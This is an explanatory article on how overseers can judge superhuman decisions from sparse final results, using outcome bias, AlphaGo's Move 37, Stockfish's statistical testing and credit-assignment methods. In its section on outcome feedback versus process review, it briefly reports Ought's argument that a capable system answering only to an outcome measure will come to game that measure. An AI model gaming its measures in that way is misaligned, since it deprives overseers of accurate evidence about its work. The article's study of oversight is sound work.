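# Judging Individual Superhuman Decisions from Sparse Final Results

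## What it means to judge a decision by its result

Judging a decision by its result means inferring from how things ended whether an earlier choice was good. Hospitals do this with death rates, and pension funds do it with their managers' returns. The inference is unreliable even when the judge is as skilled as the decision-maker, because luck and later choices also affect the result. It is even less reliable, and more tempting, when the decision-maker is much better at the task than the judge, who may have no other evidence.

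An overseer is the person or system that must judge the decisions. A decision is superhuman when the system behind it is stronger at the task than any human who could review it. Overseers of such systems often have only sparse outcome feedback, meaning one or a few results for a long series of decisions, such as a single win after a hundred moves or one year's profit after thousands of trades. Some version of this problem arises in machine learning, sports statistics, clinical audit and investment analysis, mostly with human decision-makers, and the methods used in these fields rely on a few shared concepts.

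### Good decisions and good results

The result, or outcome, is what happened in the end. Decision quality is how good a choice was given what could be known at the time, measured by comparing its expected result with those of the alternatives.

Take a doctor with two drugs for the same illness. One cures 90% of patients and the other cures 80%. They cost the same, they have the same side effects, and published trials give both figures. The doctor prescribes the 80% drug and the patient recovers. The decision was still a bad one. It took ten percentage points off the patient's chance of a cure and bought nothing in return. All four combinations of decision and result can occur:

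| | Patient recovers | Patient does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribes the 90% drug | Good decision, good result (90 times in 100) | Good decision, bad result (10 in 100) |
| Doctor prescribes the 80% drug | Bad decision, good result (80 in 100) | Bad decision, bad result (20 in 100) |

The patient still recovers four times out of five after the bad decision. Suppose an overseer cannot see the prescription and learns only whether the patient recovered. If the overseer initially considers the two drugs equally likely, a recovery raises the probability that the doctor chose well from 50% to about 53%, and a failure raises the probability that the doctor chose badly from 50% to about 67%. Either result gives the overseer only a little information, though the rare failure gives more than the common success.

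Decision analysts consider the distinction basic. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that "a decision is therefore a bet", to be judged by the stakes and the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988) quote him in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, a study of the tendency to rate the same decision higher or lower because of how it turned out. But they do not conclude that a judge should always ignore outcomes, and their reasons matter a good deal for judging superhuman systems.

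Baron and Hershey sort information by who holds it. Actor Information is what only the decision-maker knew at the time, Judge Information is what only the judge knows afterwards, and Joint Information is what both know. When the doctor and the overseer both have the two published cure rates, everything relevant is joint, so the recovery should not affect the verdict. Suppose instead that the doctor saw a reason in this patient's blood test to prefer the 80% drug, and the overseer cannot read blood tests. The recovery is then legitimate but weak evidence that the doctor chose well, because it is slightly more likely if the doctor had a good reason. In the extreme case, where a judge knows only that a space shuttle has crashed, Baron and Hershey think it reasonable to start from the hypothesis that somebody decided badly. They expect outcomes to be most useful when decision-makers know far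 more than the judge, especially if they have a motive to deceive the judge about what they know.

Ignoring the outcome is good advice for a judge who knows as much as the decision-maker but poor advice for one who knows much less, and an overseer of a superhuman system is close to the second case. The overseer can know less even if the system has no secret facts. A Go program and its human opponent look at the same board, but the human lacks the program's ability to work out what the position implies. For the overseer, lacking that ability has much the same effect as lacking facts.

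### One decision, a type of decision, a policy

We can judge a single decision (this prescription for this patient), a recurring type of decision (prescribing the 80% drug for this illness) or a policy, the rule by which a decision-maker chooses in every situation. These are easy to confuse, but results give much stronger evidence about some of them than about others.

Policies are easier to judge by their results than individual decisions are. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games in a tournament against other Go programs. We can conclude from this record that AlphaGo's policy was far stronger than its rivals' without understanding any of its moves. But we can't tell from the record whether a particular move was a mistake, because a program that much stronger can make many mistakes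 and still win if its opponents make worse ones.

Baron and Hershey compare learning from recurring types of decision to drawing cards from a deck. Drawing cards helps someone learn the share of red ones, unless they already know that the deck is an ordinary one. Baron and Hershey point out that this kind of learning works only across a sequence of similar decisions. A hospital that gives the 80% drug to thousands of patients will find out that it cures about 80% of them. To conclude that the drug was wrong for the patient with the odd blood test, the hospital has to reason from those other patients, and its reasoning is only as good as the resemblance between them and this patient. This is a problem for overseers because the superhuman decisions they most want to check are often unlike any they have seen before.

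### Value and advantage

We can make this more precise with three quantities from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its choices by trial and reward. In what follows, s is a situation, a is an action, and the policy p(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in s.

- Value, V(s): the expected final result from s when play continues under a stated policy.
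- Action value, Q(s,a): the same expectation when the decision-maker first takes action a in s and then continues under the policy.
- Advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s): the part of the result to credit to that action.

AlphaGo's training scored a win as +1, a loss as −1, and every move before the end as 0. A value of 0.4 on that scale corresponds to a 70% chance of winning, and people usually quote the percentage.

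In the doctor example, a cure counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the two drugs cure 90% and 80% of patients. If the doctors at this clinic choose between the drugs by tossing a coin, a patient has a value of 0.85, so the better drug has an advantage of +0.05 and the worse one −0.05. If they normally prescribe the better drug, the patient's value is 0.90, so the better drug has an advantage of zero and the worse one −0.10. The same prescription gets a different grade because the comparison has changed, and a decision is only good relative to stated alternatives. If the doctor could also have looked up a third drug that cures 97%, prescribing the 90% drug becomes a bad decision too.

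Whether a decision is good also depends on how it is followed up. A decision to operate can be right in a hospital with excellent aftercare and wrong in one without it. AlphaGo evaluated positions in two ways. A neural network predicted who would win if a strong but slow policy played both sides, and a rollout used a much weaker and faster policy to play the game out from that position. The two can give different numbers for the same position and both be correct, because they describe different players. In tests by Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo played best when it gave them equal weight.

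Go has no dice or hidden cards, so in principle every position has an optimal value, which is the result under perfect play. No one can compute this value, because there are roughly 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves. An estimated 70% chance of winning therefore reflects uncertainty about how imperfect players will continue. Measured against perfect play, no move has a positive advantage, because the best move scores zero and a mistake scores below zero. If a judge already sees how strong a brilliant move is, playing it doesn't raise the judge's evaluation, and the move's merit lies entirely in avoiding the drop that other moves would have caused.

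### Move 37

Final results appeal to overseers of superhuman systems because anyone can see who won without understanding the decision. The most famous superhuman decision so far is a good test of how much an overseer can learn from the result alone.

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 world titles, and won four of them. In game 2, playing black, it played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, a "shoulder hit" that is usually played closer to the side of the board. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a post on the computer science blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, describes what followed. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commenting live, thought someone had transmitted the move wrongly. The blogger first took it for a beginner's move. Lee spent more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes on his reply. Google later put the chance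 of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, but that figure measures only how unusual the move was and doesn't indicate how likely it was to win.

AlphaGo won after 211 moves. The American Go E-Journal reported that, according to team leader Demis Hassabis, the program's estimated chance of winning had been high from about the midway point, while professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. An overseer who had only the commentators' opinions and the final result would be inclined to conclude that the humans were wrong and the move was brilliant.

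Hassabis still takes roughly that view. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), he writes that the move "proved to be decisive" and that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Others read the game differently from the start. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Google's running report on the match, the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk attributed the defeat to mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* denied outright that move 37 had won the game, citing expert commentary that put Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. It also raised the question of who, besides AlphaGo, could now check the human commentators, which is the problem an overseer faces.

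AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, a later Go program, which would have made another exchange first and then played the same move as AlphaGo's Move 37. In the thread *What was so great about Move 37*, KataGo's main developer wrote that, according to stronger modern programs, the evaluation hardly changes through that move or the two or three around it, and both players had other options that were about equally good. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search.

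The remark about the alternatives is evidence against calling move 37 "decisive". If other moves were about as good, move 37 had almost no advantage over them, however useful its stone became later, and a different stone might have become useful too. The flat evaluation alone is not evidence against the move, since the best move on the board would also leave it flat.

However, KataGo evaluates a position as if players like itself will continue from it, and AlphaGo was playing Lee Sedol, who lost a quarter of an hour to the surprise and later made mistakes because he was short of time. Against him, the move may have been worth more than the programs' evaluations indicate, or it may have been worth nothing extra. We can't tell which, because nobody replayed game 2 from move 36 with a quieter continuation against the same Lee Sedol.

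So the win shows only that the move was not bad enough to lose the game. The five games together support a much stronger claim about the policy. Trusting the policy gives some reason to trust the move, but that reason comes from AlphaGo's whole record and would have been nearly as good if AlphaGo had lost game 2. The better evidence about move 37 itself came from a stronger judge comparing it with the alternatives, but people overseeing a frontier system have no such judge.

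An overseer who used the system's own estimate instead could be misled, as Game 4 shows. Lee played an unexpected move 78, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. According to tweets by Hassabis in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), the value network's output was still around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87. For eight moves, the best available estimate of the position was badly wrong. AlphaGo lost the game, but from the loss alone an overseer could tell only that something had gone wrong, not where.

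### Outcome feedback and process review

Outcome feedback is information about how a decision turned out. The main alternative is process review, which means judging the steps or reasoning behind the decision. Ought, the research organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, makes the same distinction for machine learning systems. Outcome-based systems learn from supervision of final results, while process-based systems break a task into parts that humans can understand, and humans supervise the reasoning steps directly. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well, although they had no record of similar telescopes to go by. For an AI adviser on business decisions, outcome feedback would mean training on returns, whereas process review would mean that a human supervisor, helped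 by AI tools, judges each proposed action before anyone knows its result.

Ought prefers process on two grounds. For tasks such as forecasting over decades or setting policy, gathering outcomes is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". And a capable system that answers only to an outcome measure will eventually have an incentive to game the measure. Against this, Ought concedes that in computer vision and language processing the systems trained end to end on outcomes beat the more structured ones. (Which kind of feedback trains better models is a separate question from how to judge a decision already taken.)

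The more serious problem with process review is that the reviewer has to be able to follow the process, which is hard when the decision is superhuman. Redmond was one of the best-qualified people available to judge move 37, and his reaction was in effect a process review. He at first thought the move had to be an error, though it was a good one. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone could give a practical explanation of the move in words, because it rests on a judgement about which positions will prove good over the next 50 to 100 moves.

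*Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) uses the example of a system that sorts insurance claims into routine handling or specialist review. A reviewer can compare the system's choices with later outcomes or experts' labels. A reviewer can also test whether the choices are consistent with one another, meaning that they shift as they should when the probabilities or the stakes change, according to a stated standard such as maximising expected utility. This second test requires neither outcomes nor an understanding of how the system makes its choices, but a fully consistent system can still have its probabilities wrong. Helzner also warns that labels sometimes only reflect outcomes. If a decision is labelled "correct" merely because the claim never became expensive, the test set may treat a lucky mistake as a correct answer.

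### What decides how much a result reveals

Decisions are much easier to judge by their results in some tasks than in others, largely because some tasks are repeated more often. The doctor's ten-point mistake can't be seen in one patient's result, but it is plain across several thousand patients. The results must be separate, however, so a thousand moves from ten games give an overseer only ten results. When Silver and colleagues first trained their value network on complete human games, it memorised who had won instead of learning to evaluate positions, because successive positions differ by a single stone and share one final result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. When they instead used 30 million positions, each from a different game, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

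A large effect can make up for a lack of repetition. If the doctor had been choosing between the 90% drug and one that cures 5% of patients, a single recovery would have raised the overseer's confidence that the doctor chose well from 50% to about 95%. But a strong decision-maker seldom makes errors that large, so most of the errors left to find are small.

The earlier a decision comes, the harder it is for an overseer to judge it by the final result, because every later decision also affects that result. After move 37, AlphaGo and Lee each made 87 more moves. Chance also makes the result harder to interpret, even when no one makes any further decisions. Helzner notes that an insurance claim that looked routine on all the available evidence can still deteriorate for reasons that no reasonable procedure could have anticipated.

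Finally, judging a decision requires comparing it with the alternatives, but the result shows only what followed from the option chosen. The doctor sees what happened on the drug the patient took, but never what would have happened on the other. Go is unusual because a program can return to the same position repeatedly and try other moves. AlphaGo's Q(s,a) was an average over all the simulated continuations that passed through a given move, so a decision made once in the game could be tried thousands of times in simulation. That requires a simulator with the right rules and plausible players. The insurer has no such simulator. It learns months or years later what became of a claim it treated as routine, but never what specialist review of that claim would have changed.

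## How many results it takes to tell a good decision from a bad one

Before looking at a set of results, an overseer can calculate how much it could learn from them about a decision. The calculation requires only a guess at how often the good option succeeds and how often the bad one does. It is worth doing because the results often couldn't settle the question, whatever they turned out to be.

### What one result is worth

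Suppose a system chooses between two options, one that wins 60% of the time and one that wins 55%. The overseer knows both rates but can't see which option the system took, and then the system loses. A loss follows the worse option 45% of the time and the better option 40% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the odds that the system chose badly:

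new odds = old odds × P(loss | worse option) / P(loss | better option) = old odds × 0.45 / 0.40

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, and here it equals 1.125. An overseer who began with a 50% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 1, has odds of 1.125 to 1 after the loss, a suspicion of about 53%. A win would have lowered it to about 48%. An overseer who began with a 5% suspicion would end up at 5.6% after the loss.

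Likelihood ratios from separate results multiply. Twenty-five losses in a row would raise the odds that the decision was bad from even to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. But even the worse option wins more often than it loses, so such a run would almost never happen. In a typical mix of wins and losses, most of the evidence cancels out.

The same point looks starker in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A win-or-loss result with a probability p of a win carries

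H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits,

which reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 0.5. Most of that bit is about luck, however. The part that concerns the decision is the amount by which the result reduces the overseer's uncertainty about which option the system took. If the two options are equally likely beforehand, the overall chance of a win is 57.5%, and the useful part is

H(0.575) − ½ [H(0.60) + H(0.55)] ≈ 0.9837 − 0.9819 ≈ 0.002 bits.

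A loss can surprise the overseer and still provide almost no information about whether the decision was good. Several results together provide at most the sum of the information from each, so settling that question fully would take more than 500 results.

### How many results a comparison needs

Overseers seldom know the two success rates in advance. More often they have one batch of results for each option and have to estimate both rates from them. If the true rates are p1 and p2, the number of results needed for each option is roughly

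n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)] / (p1−p2)²

The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. Dividing it by n and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical amount by which the observed gap between the options differs from the true gap. The other two numbers, 1.96 and 0.84, reflect conventional choices about acceptable error rates. An overseer who reacts only to gaps of at least 1.96 standard errors will raise a false alarm 5% of the time when the options are equally good. If the true gap is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, the overseer has an 80% chance of detecting it. The formula gives the n at which the true gap equals the sum, 2.80 standard errors.

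| Success rates of the two options | Suspicion after one failure, starting from 50% | Information about the decision in one result | Results needed for each option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 59% | 51% | 0.00007 bits | about 38,000 |
| 60% and 55% | 53% | 0.002 bits | about 1,530 |
| 99% and 98% | 67% | 0.001 bits | about 2,300 |
| 90% and 80% (the doctor's two drugs) | 67% | 0.014 bits | about 200 |
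| 60% and 20% | 67% | 0.12 bits | about 20 |

The number of results needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so an error half as large takes about four times as many results to find. A gap of one point takes about 25 times as many as a gap of five points.

Suppose move 37 against Lee Sedol raised AlphaGo's chance of winning from 55% to 60%, which would make it an excellent move. Showing this from results would take about 1,530 games continued from that position with the move and another 1,530 with the alternative. At one game a day, Lee would need more than eight years to play them all, and he would have to play each game without remembering the earlier ones.

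### When a few results are enough

The last row of the table differs from the others because the blunder is large enough to show up quickly. With success rates of 60% and 20%, twenty attempts at each option would typically produce 12 successes for the better option and 4 for the worse. If the overseer already knows the rates and only wants to find out which option the system is using, three successes in a row cut a 50% suspicion that it is using the worse one to under 4%.

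Small differences are also easier to detect when chance has little influence on the results. The gap between 99% and 98% is one point, the same as the gap between 60% and 59%, but detecting it takes about 2,300 results per option instead of 38,000, because results vary much less when options nearly always succeed. In the extreme case where one option always works and the other works half the time, a single failure proves that the system chose the second, while a single success only halves the odds that it did.

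Decisions near the end of a task often meet both conditions. A chess player who could give checkmate but delivers stalemate has turned a certain win into a draw, and the result proves the mistake.

A modest record can also rule out frequent disasters. If an option failed more than 1% of the time, 300 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. An overseer who has seen 300 straight successes can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, provided the next cases resemble the first 300. But the overseer could not use the same record to tell a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%.

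### What a larger sample cannot fix

The formula assumes that the two batches of results differ only in the decision under test. A statistical analysis on the chess site Lichess shows how this assumption fails for single moves. Suppose someone compares the results of games with and without a certain opening move. Players who choose better openings also tend to play the middlegame better, so the comparison credits the opening move with some of their later skill. Good moves look better than they are, and bad moves look worse. The bias doesn't shrink as the database grows, so a larger sample only makes the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate. According to the analysis, such comparisons are probably still useful despite the bias, which seems fair when the gap is large and the players are of similar strength.

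Testing many decisions also makes false alarms more likely. An overseer who checks 100 good decisions, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, should expect about five to look bad. Similarly, trying the same idea repeatedly makes it more likely to pass by luck. A worthless idea with a 5% chance of passing each time has about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

### How chess programmers test a superhuman player

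The developers of the chess program Stockfish say it is stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. No grandmaster can tell by looking at a proposed change whether it will make the program choose better moves, so the developers have the new version play the old one and count the results. Their procedure is a good example of what it takes to judge by results alone.

They measure strength in Elo points, named after Arpad Elo, who devised the system for rating human players. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from the international chess federation, gives the formula for the expected score of player A, with rating Ra, against player B, with rating Rb:

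E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Expected score counts a win as 1 and a draw as ½. CHANCE's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that an advantage of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Between nearly equal players, one Elo point adds about 0.14 percentage points to the expected score. A player who scores 60% is about 36 Elo points stronger than one who scores 55% against the same opponent. For a top chess program, that is close to the gain from one major version to the next. The Stockfish project rates version 19, from September 2026, up to 44 Elo points above version 18. A single change to the program usually adds one or two points.

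To find gains that small without wasting games, developers use the sequential probability ratio test. A test with a fixed sample size has to run to the end even if the answer becomes obvious early, and its error rates no longer hold if someone keeps looking at the results and stops when they are pleasing. The sequential test allows for repeated looks from the start. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for chess programmers, sets out the steps:

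1. The developer states two hypotheses. H0 might be that the change gains nothing, and H1 that it gains 5 Elo points.
2. The developer chooses α, the acceptable chance of accepting a change when H0 is true, and β, the acceptable chance of rejecting one when H1 is true.
3. After each batch of games, software updates the log-likelihood ratio: the logarithm of the probability of the results so far under H1, divided by their probability under H0.
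4. The match stops when this number reaches an upper bound of about ln((1−β)/α), which means accepting H1, or a lower bound of about ln(β/(1−α)), which means accepting H0. If α and β are both 5%, the bounds are +2.94 and −2.94.

This is the earlier Bayes calculation with logarithms, so the evidence adds instead of multiplying. In the example with win rates of 60% and 55%, each loss adds ln(1.125), or about 0.118, to the evidence that the system is using the worse option, and each win subtracts about 0.087. The bound of 2.94 is the logarithm of 19, the odds that 25 straight losses would produce. On average the test would reach one of its bounds after about 520 results, while a fixed-size test with the same known win rates and error rates would need about 1,050. Both figures are below the 1,530 per option in the table mainly because the overseer here already knows the two win rates. Hospitals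 use related methods to monitor surgeons as their results come in.

In one test recorded in the guide, the new version won 1,197 games, lost 1,030 and drew 1,959, for a score of 52.0% over 4,186 games. The estimated gain was 13.87 Elo points, with a 95% margin of 7.58 either way. The test compared two hypotheses, a gain of 0 points and a gain of 5, and the log-likelihood ratio passed its upper bound of 2.89, so the developers could accept the change. Even after more than 4,000 games, the true gain could plausibly have been anywhere from about 6 to 21 points.

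Engine developers also remove one source of luck by playing every opening twice, with the two versions swapping colours. *Repeating games with switched colors reduces Elo error* (2020), a discussion among chess programmers, describes this as standard practice. If an opening strongly favours White, each version is likely to win once, and the pair is level. If the games were counted separately, that win and loss would look like random variation in the programs' play. Stockfish's developers therefore analyse the games in pairs, which have five possible scores from 0 to 2 points, and *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* reports that this saves a substantial amount of testing.

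### How many games Stockfish needs

Fishtest distributes Stockfish's test games to volunteers' computers. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a normal change has to pass two rounds. Each side gets 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move in the first round, and 60 seconds plus 0.6 in the second. The first round tests a gain of 0 points against a gain of 2, and the second tests 0.5 against 2.5. These are "normalized" Elo points, which Stockfish's developers scale by how much the results vary, so that the expected length of a test doesn't depend on how many games are drawn or which openings are used.

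A change from February 2026 made Stockfish skip more lines of analysis when its position was improving. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) reports that the new version won 23,291 games, lost 22,895 and drew 43,286 in the fast round of testing, and won 24,537, lost 24,098 and drew 47,245 in the slow round. It scored about 50.2% in each round, a gain of roughly 1.5 ordinary Elo points. A single processor core would have needed about 230 days to play all 185,352 games, based on the developers' estimates of half a minute for a fast game and three minutes for a slow one.

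Pairing the games in the slow round cut the number the developers needed for the same precision by more than half. The two versions finished level in 26,880 of the 47,940 pairs, and the remaining variation was less than half what the same games would have shown if counted separately. The reduction depends on the openings and the programs, and in the 4,186-game test it was only about 3%.

Other changes have needed far fewer or far more games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260610-1037* (2026) records a small speed improvement that passed its fast round after 57,248 games. A change to one part of the search, recorded in *Dev Builds » 20260419-0515* (2026), passed after 677,344 games, with 1,260 more wins than losses and an estimated gain of about 0.65 Elo points. A sequential test tends to run longest when the true gain is about midway between the two hypotheses, because the results then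 favour neither.

These numbers are high partly because Stockfish is already so strong. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists 0 and 10 points as the usual hypotheses for ordinary engines, 0 and 5 for the top 200, and 0 and 2 for Stockfish's fast round. As a program improves, the changes still worth finding get smaller, and the number of games needed to detect one rises with the inverse square of its size. In the forum thread *sprt and margin of error*, Gary Linscott noted that Fishtest's settings suit small improvements and that someone expecting a gain of 60 or 70 points would probably choose different ones.

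Stockfish's developers treat a pass with caution even after all these games. The *Fishtest faq* generally limits developers to four or five attempts at one idea, because each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. It also warns that the estimated gains of successful changes are too high on average, because a change that got lucky is more likely to pass. When the developers later measure the combined effect of many accepted changes, it is typically smaller than the sum of the separate estimates. An overseer who selects decisions for their good results, and then uses the same results to estimate how good those decisions were, will also overestimate them on average.

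### A better policy can still make a worse move

All of these tests evaluate a change to a policy and, like AlphaGo's tournament record, can't show whether a particular move was good. A change that gains 1.5 Elo points can make the program play worse in many positions as long as it plays better in enough others.

The verdict also holds only for the conditions of the test. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) records a change that passed the fast round over 134,144 games and then failed the slow round over 75,360. The first result may have been luck, or the change may have helped only when the program had little time per move. An overseer who saw only the fast games would have approved the change with considerable confidence.

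Chess programmers can repeat a comparison as often as they like, but a fund manager who gets one result a year may retire before there are enough results to judge their decisions.

### Learning from one bit per episode

Developers of language models face the same shortage of information when they train on results. In reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable answer, the model writes a long attempt, and a program marks the whole attempt as a success or a failure. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated how little information that mark can contain.

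Ord compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. Each token can supply up to about 16 bits early in training and perhaps 3 bits once the model can predict most of the text. A success-or-failure mark supplies at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds at the task half the time. If the model succeeds 99% of the time, the mark supplies about 0.08 bits. The reasoning models of 2025 often wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they received less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guessed that they used a million tokens per attempt on tasks that took people an hour or two. He estimates that reinforcement learning supplies between a thousand and a million times less information than pre-training for the same amount of computing.

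Ord calls these figures ceilings because a model may learn less from either method. Scoring partial success could raise the ceiling for reinforcement learning. Some bits are also worth more than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, unlike the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Ord's best guess is that training on results makes a model very capable at narrow tasks but gives it little of the breadth that comes from pre-training.

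*LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, had tested a prediction based on the same argument. LoRA leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on instead. If each attempt supplies only about one bit, a very small add-on should be able to hold everything the model learns from reinforcement learning. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which would supply at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The smallest possible add-on for the 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training the whole model.

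The experiment is consistent with the bits-per-episode argument but doesn't measure how many bits the model absorbed. It shows that a small change to the model was enough. This might be because the results carried little information, or because the model already had most of the necessary skill and had only to use it more reliably.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post replying to Ord, favours an explanation of the second kind. It points out that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which would be nearly impossible with pre-training. It also points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token provides far more bits but works less well. The post argues that this is because most of the extra bits concern incidental wording and act as noise, while the single bit from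 the result is entirely about success.

The post is explicitly speculative, and its central idea develops Ord's own remark that some bits are worth more than others. It also accepts the bit limit for a system learning from scratch. A model that almost never succeeds gets almost no information from its failures, so developers first have to raise its success rate to a reasonable level by other means.

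None of this helps an overseer much in judging a single decision. Training works because it combines hundreds of thousands of results into one improved policy, and nobody has to know which step of a given attempt deserved the credit. To judge each of 100 moves in one game, when every move is as likely to be bad as good, an overseer needs 100 bits of information. The final result contains at most one bit. Theorists have studied how the number of games required grows as the series of decisions gets longer.

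## Dividing one final result among the decisions behind it

In 1961 Marvin Minsky wrote about distributing "credit for success of a complex strategy among the many decisions" behind it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem (quoted in Li, Lee and Bareinboim, *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, 2026). A single win doesn't show how good each move was, so that information has to come from elsewhere, such as other games, estimates of each position's strength, a simulator, or a reader who goes through the record of play.

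### Sharing out the result

The simplest method is to credit every action with the whole final result and average over many runs. In a game, for example, every move scores 1 after a win and 0 after a loss. After one game this is useless, because every move has the same score. After thousands of games, a move that wins 60% of the time from some position will have a higher average than one that wins 55% of the time, provided the later play is equally strong in both groups. REINFORCE, a training algorithm from 1992, uses this method, making every action in a run more likely in proportion to the result. The comparison takes so many games because each move's score also includes the effects of all the other moves and of luck.

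Subtracting a baseline removes some of this noise. If a program wins 90% of its games, raw results usually reward its moves, including most of the bad ones. Subtracting 0.90 gives each move +0.10 after a win and −0.90 after a loss. According to Li and colleagues, the baseline can depend on the situation but not on the action, or it will bias the learning. A natural baseline is the value of the situation the decision-maker faced. A move made with a 30% chance of winning then gets +0.70 if the game ends in a win, and a move made with a 95% chance gets +0.05. Both scores still include the effects of everything that happened after the move.

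Temporal-difference learning cuts off most of what happened afterwards. It credits an action only with the change in value between one situation and the next. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 60% to 65% between a player's turns, the move gets +0.05, however the game ends. The general formula is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is any immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In a game with no reward before the end and no discounting, δ is just the change in value. The learner also uses δ to improve its value estimates, by moving V(s) a little way towards r + γV(s′). The final result corrects the value of the last position, which corrects the one before it, and so on back to the opening.

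A toy problem in *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) shows how temporal-difference learning uses more of the available runs. Two starting situations lead to the same third situation, where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. If the policy chooses at random, both starting situations are worth 0.5. A learner that averages final results can estimate the value of a starting situation only from runs that began there. Temporal-difference learning also uses runs that began in the other, because they passed through the same third situation.

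This method has two drawbacks. Li and colleagues point out that when only the end of a task earns a reward, the simplest version moves credit back one step per run. The first of 100 actions therefore gets no credit until about the hundredth run. Versions that look several steps ahead are faster. The more serious drawback for an overseer is that the credit is only as accurate as the value estimates. AlphaGo's estimate in game 4 fell eight moves too late, so using changes in it to assign credit would have placed the blame on the wrong part of the game.

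### Separating skill from luck

Pan and Schölkopf begin with an example in which two people buy lottery tickets with their favourite numbers, and one wins a million dollars. The winner's choice led to the prize, but it was no better than the loser's, because every set of numbers had the same expected return. Pan and Schölkopf's method applies this reasoning to long series of decisions.

They split each step in two. The decision-maker takes action a in situation s, and then "nature", an imaginary second player, chooses the next situation s′. Nature's policy is the transition probability p(s′|s,a), the chance that each possible situation follows. Each player's move has an advantage. If the only reward is the final result and there is no discounting, the advantages at step t are

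skill: A_t = E[V(s_{t+1}) | s_t, a_t] − V(s_t)

luck: B_t = V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1}) | s_t, a_t]

The expectation E[...] is the average value of the next situation, weighted by the probability of each chance outcome. In a dice game, it is the player's chance of winning after choosing a move but before the throw. A_t is therefore the change caused by the choice, and B_t is the change caused by the throw. The two add up to V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), the total change in value over the step.

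Adding up these changes over a run makes every intermediate value cancel, since it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the last value and the first remain. The last value is the result itself, G, so

G = V(s_0) + ΣA_t + ΣB_t.

The result equals the starting value plus the sum of the advantages and luck terms. (With discounting and rewards along the way, the general form is G = V(s_0) + Σγ^t(A_t + γB_t).) The equation holds exactly for every run, whoever made the decisions.

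Here is a short dice game with two decisions:

| Event | Change in win probability | Win probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 |
| First decision | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| First throw | +0.35 | 0.80 |
| Second decision | −0.02 | 0.78 |
| Last throw | +0.22 | 1.00 |

The player won although both decisions lowered the win probability. Skill contributed −0.07 and luck +0.57. If the last throw had gone the other way, the win probability would have dropped from 0.78 to zero, making the luck term for that throw −0.78, but the grades of the two decisions would have been the same.

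The simpler methods assign the wrong credit in this game. Crediting each decision with the final result minus the starting value gives both +0.50. Temporal-difference credit from one turn to the next gives the first decision +0.30 and the second +0.20, because each change in value includes the luck of the throw that followed. This does little harm in training, because the luck averages to zero over many runs of the same situation and action, and the average credit approaches the true advantage. But an overseer grading these two decisions has only one run, so the luck doesn't average out.

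To calculate the skill and luck terms, the overseer needs to know which chance events could have followed each decision, how likely each was, and the value of every situation under a stated policy, including the situations that didn't occur. In backgammon, the dice probabilities are known and a strong program can supply the values. A poker method called AIVAT uses known card probabilities similarly. Nobody has a full list of possible chance events and their probabilities for a patient or a stock market. Pan and Schölkopf note that the transition probabilities are usually unknown and the possible next situations usually too numerous to sum over. They therefore train a neural network to sort what happens next into a small number of categories, which stand in for the chance events.

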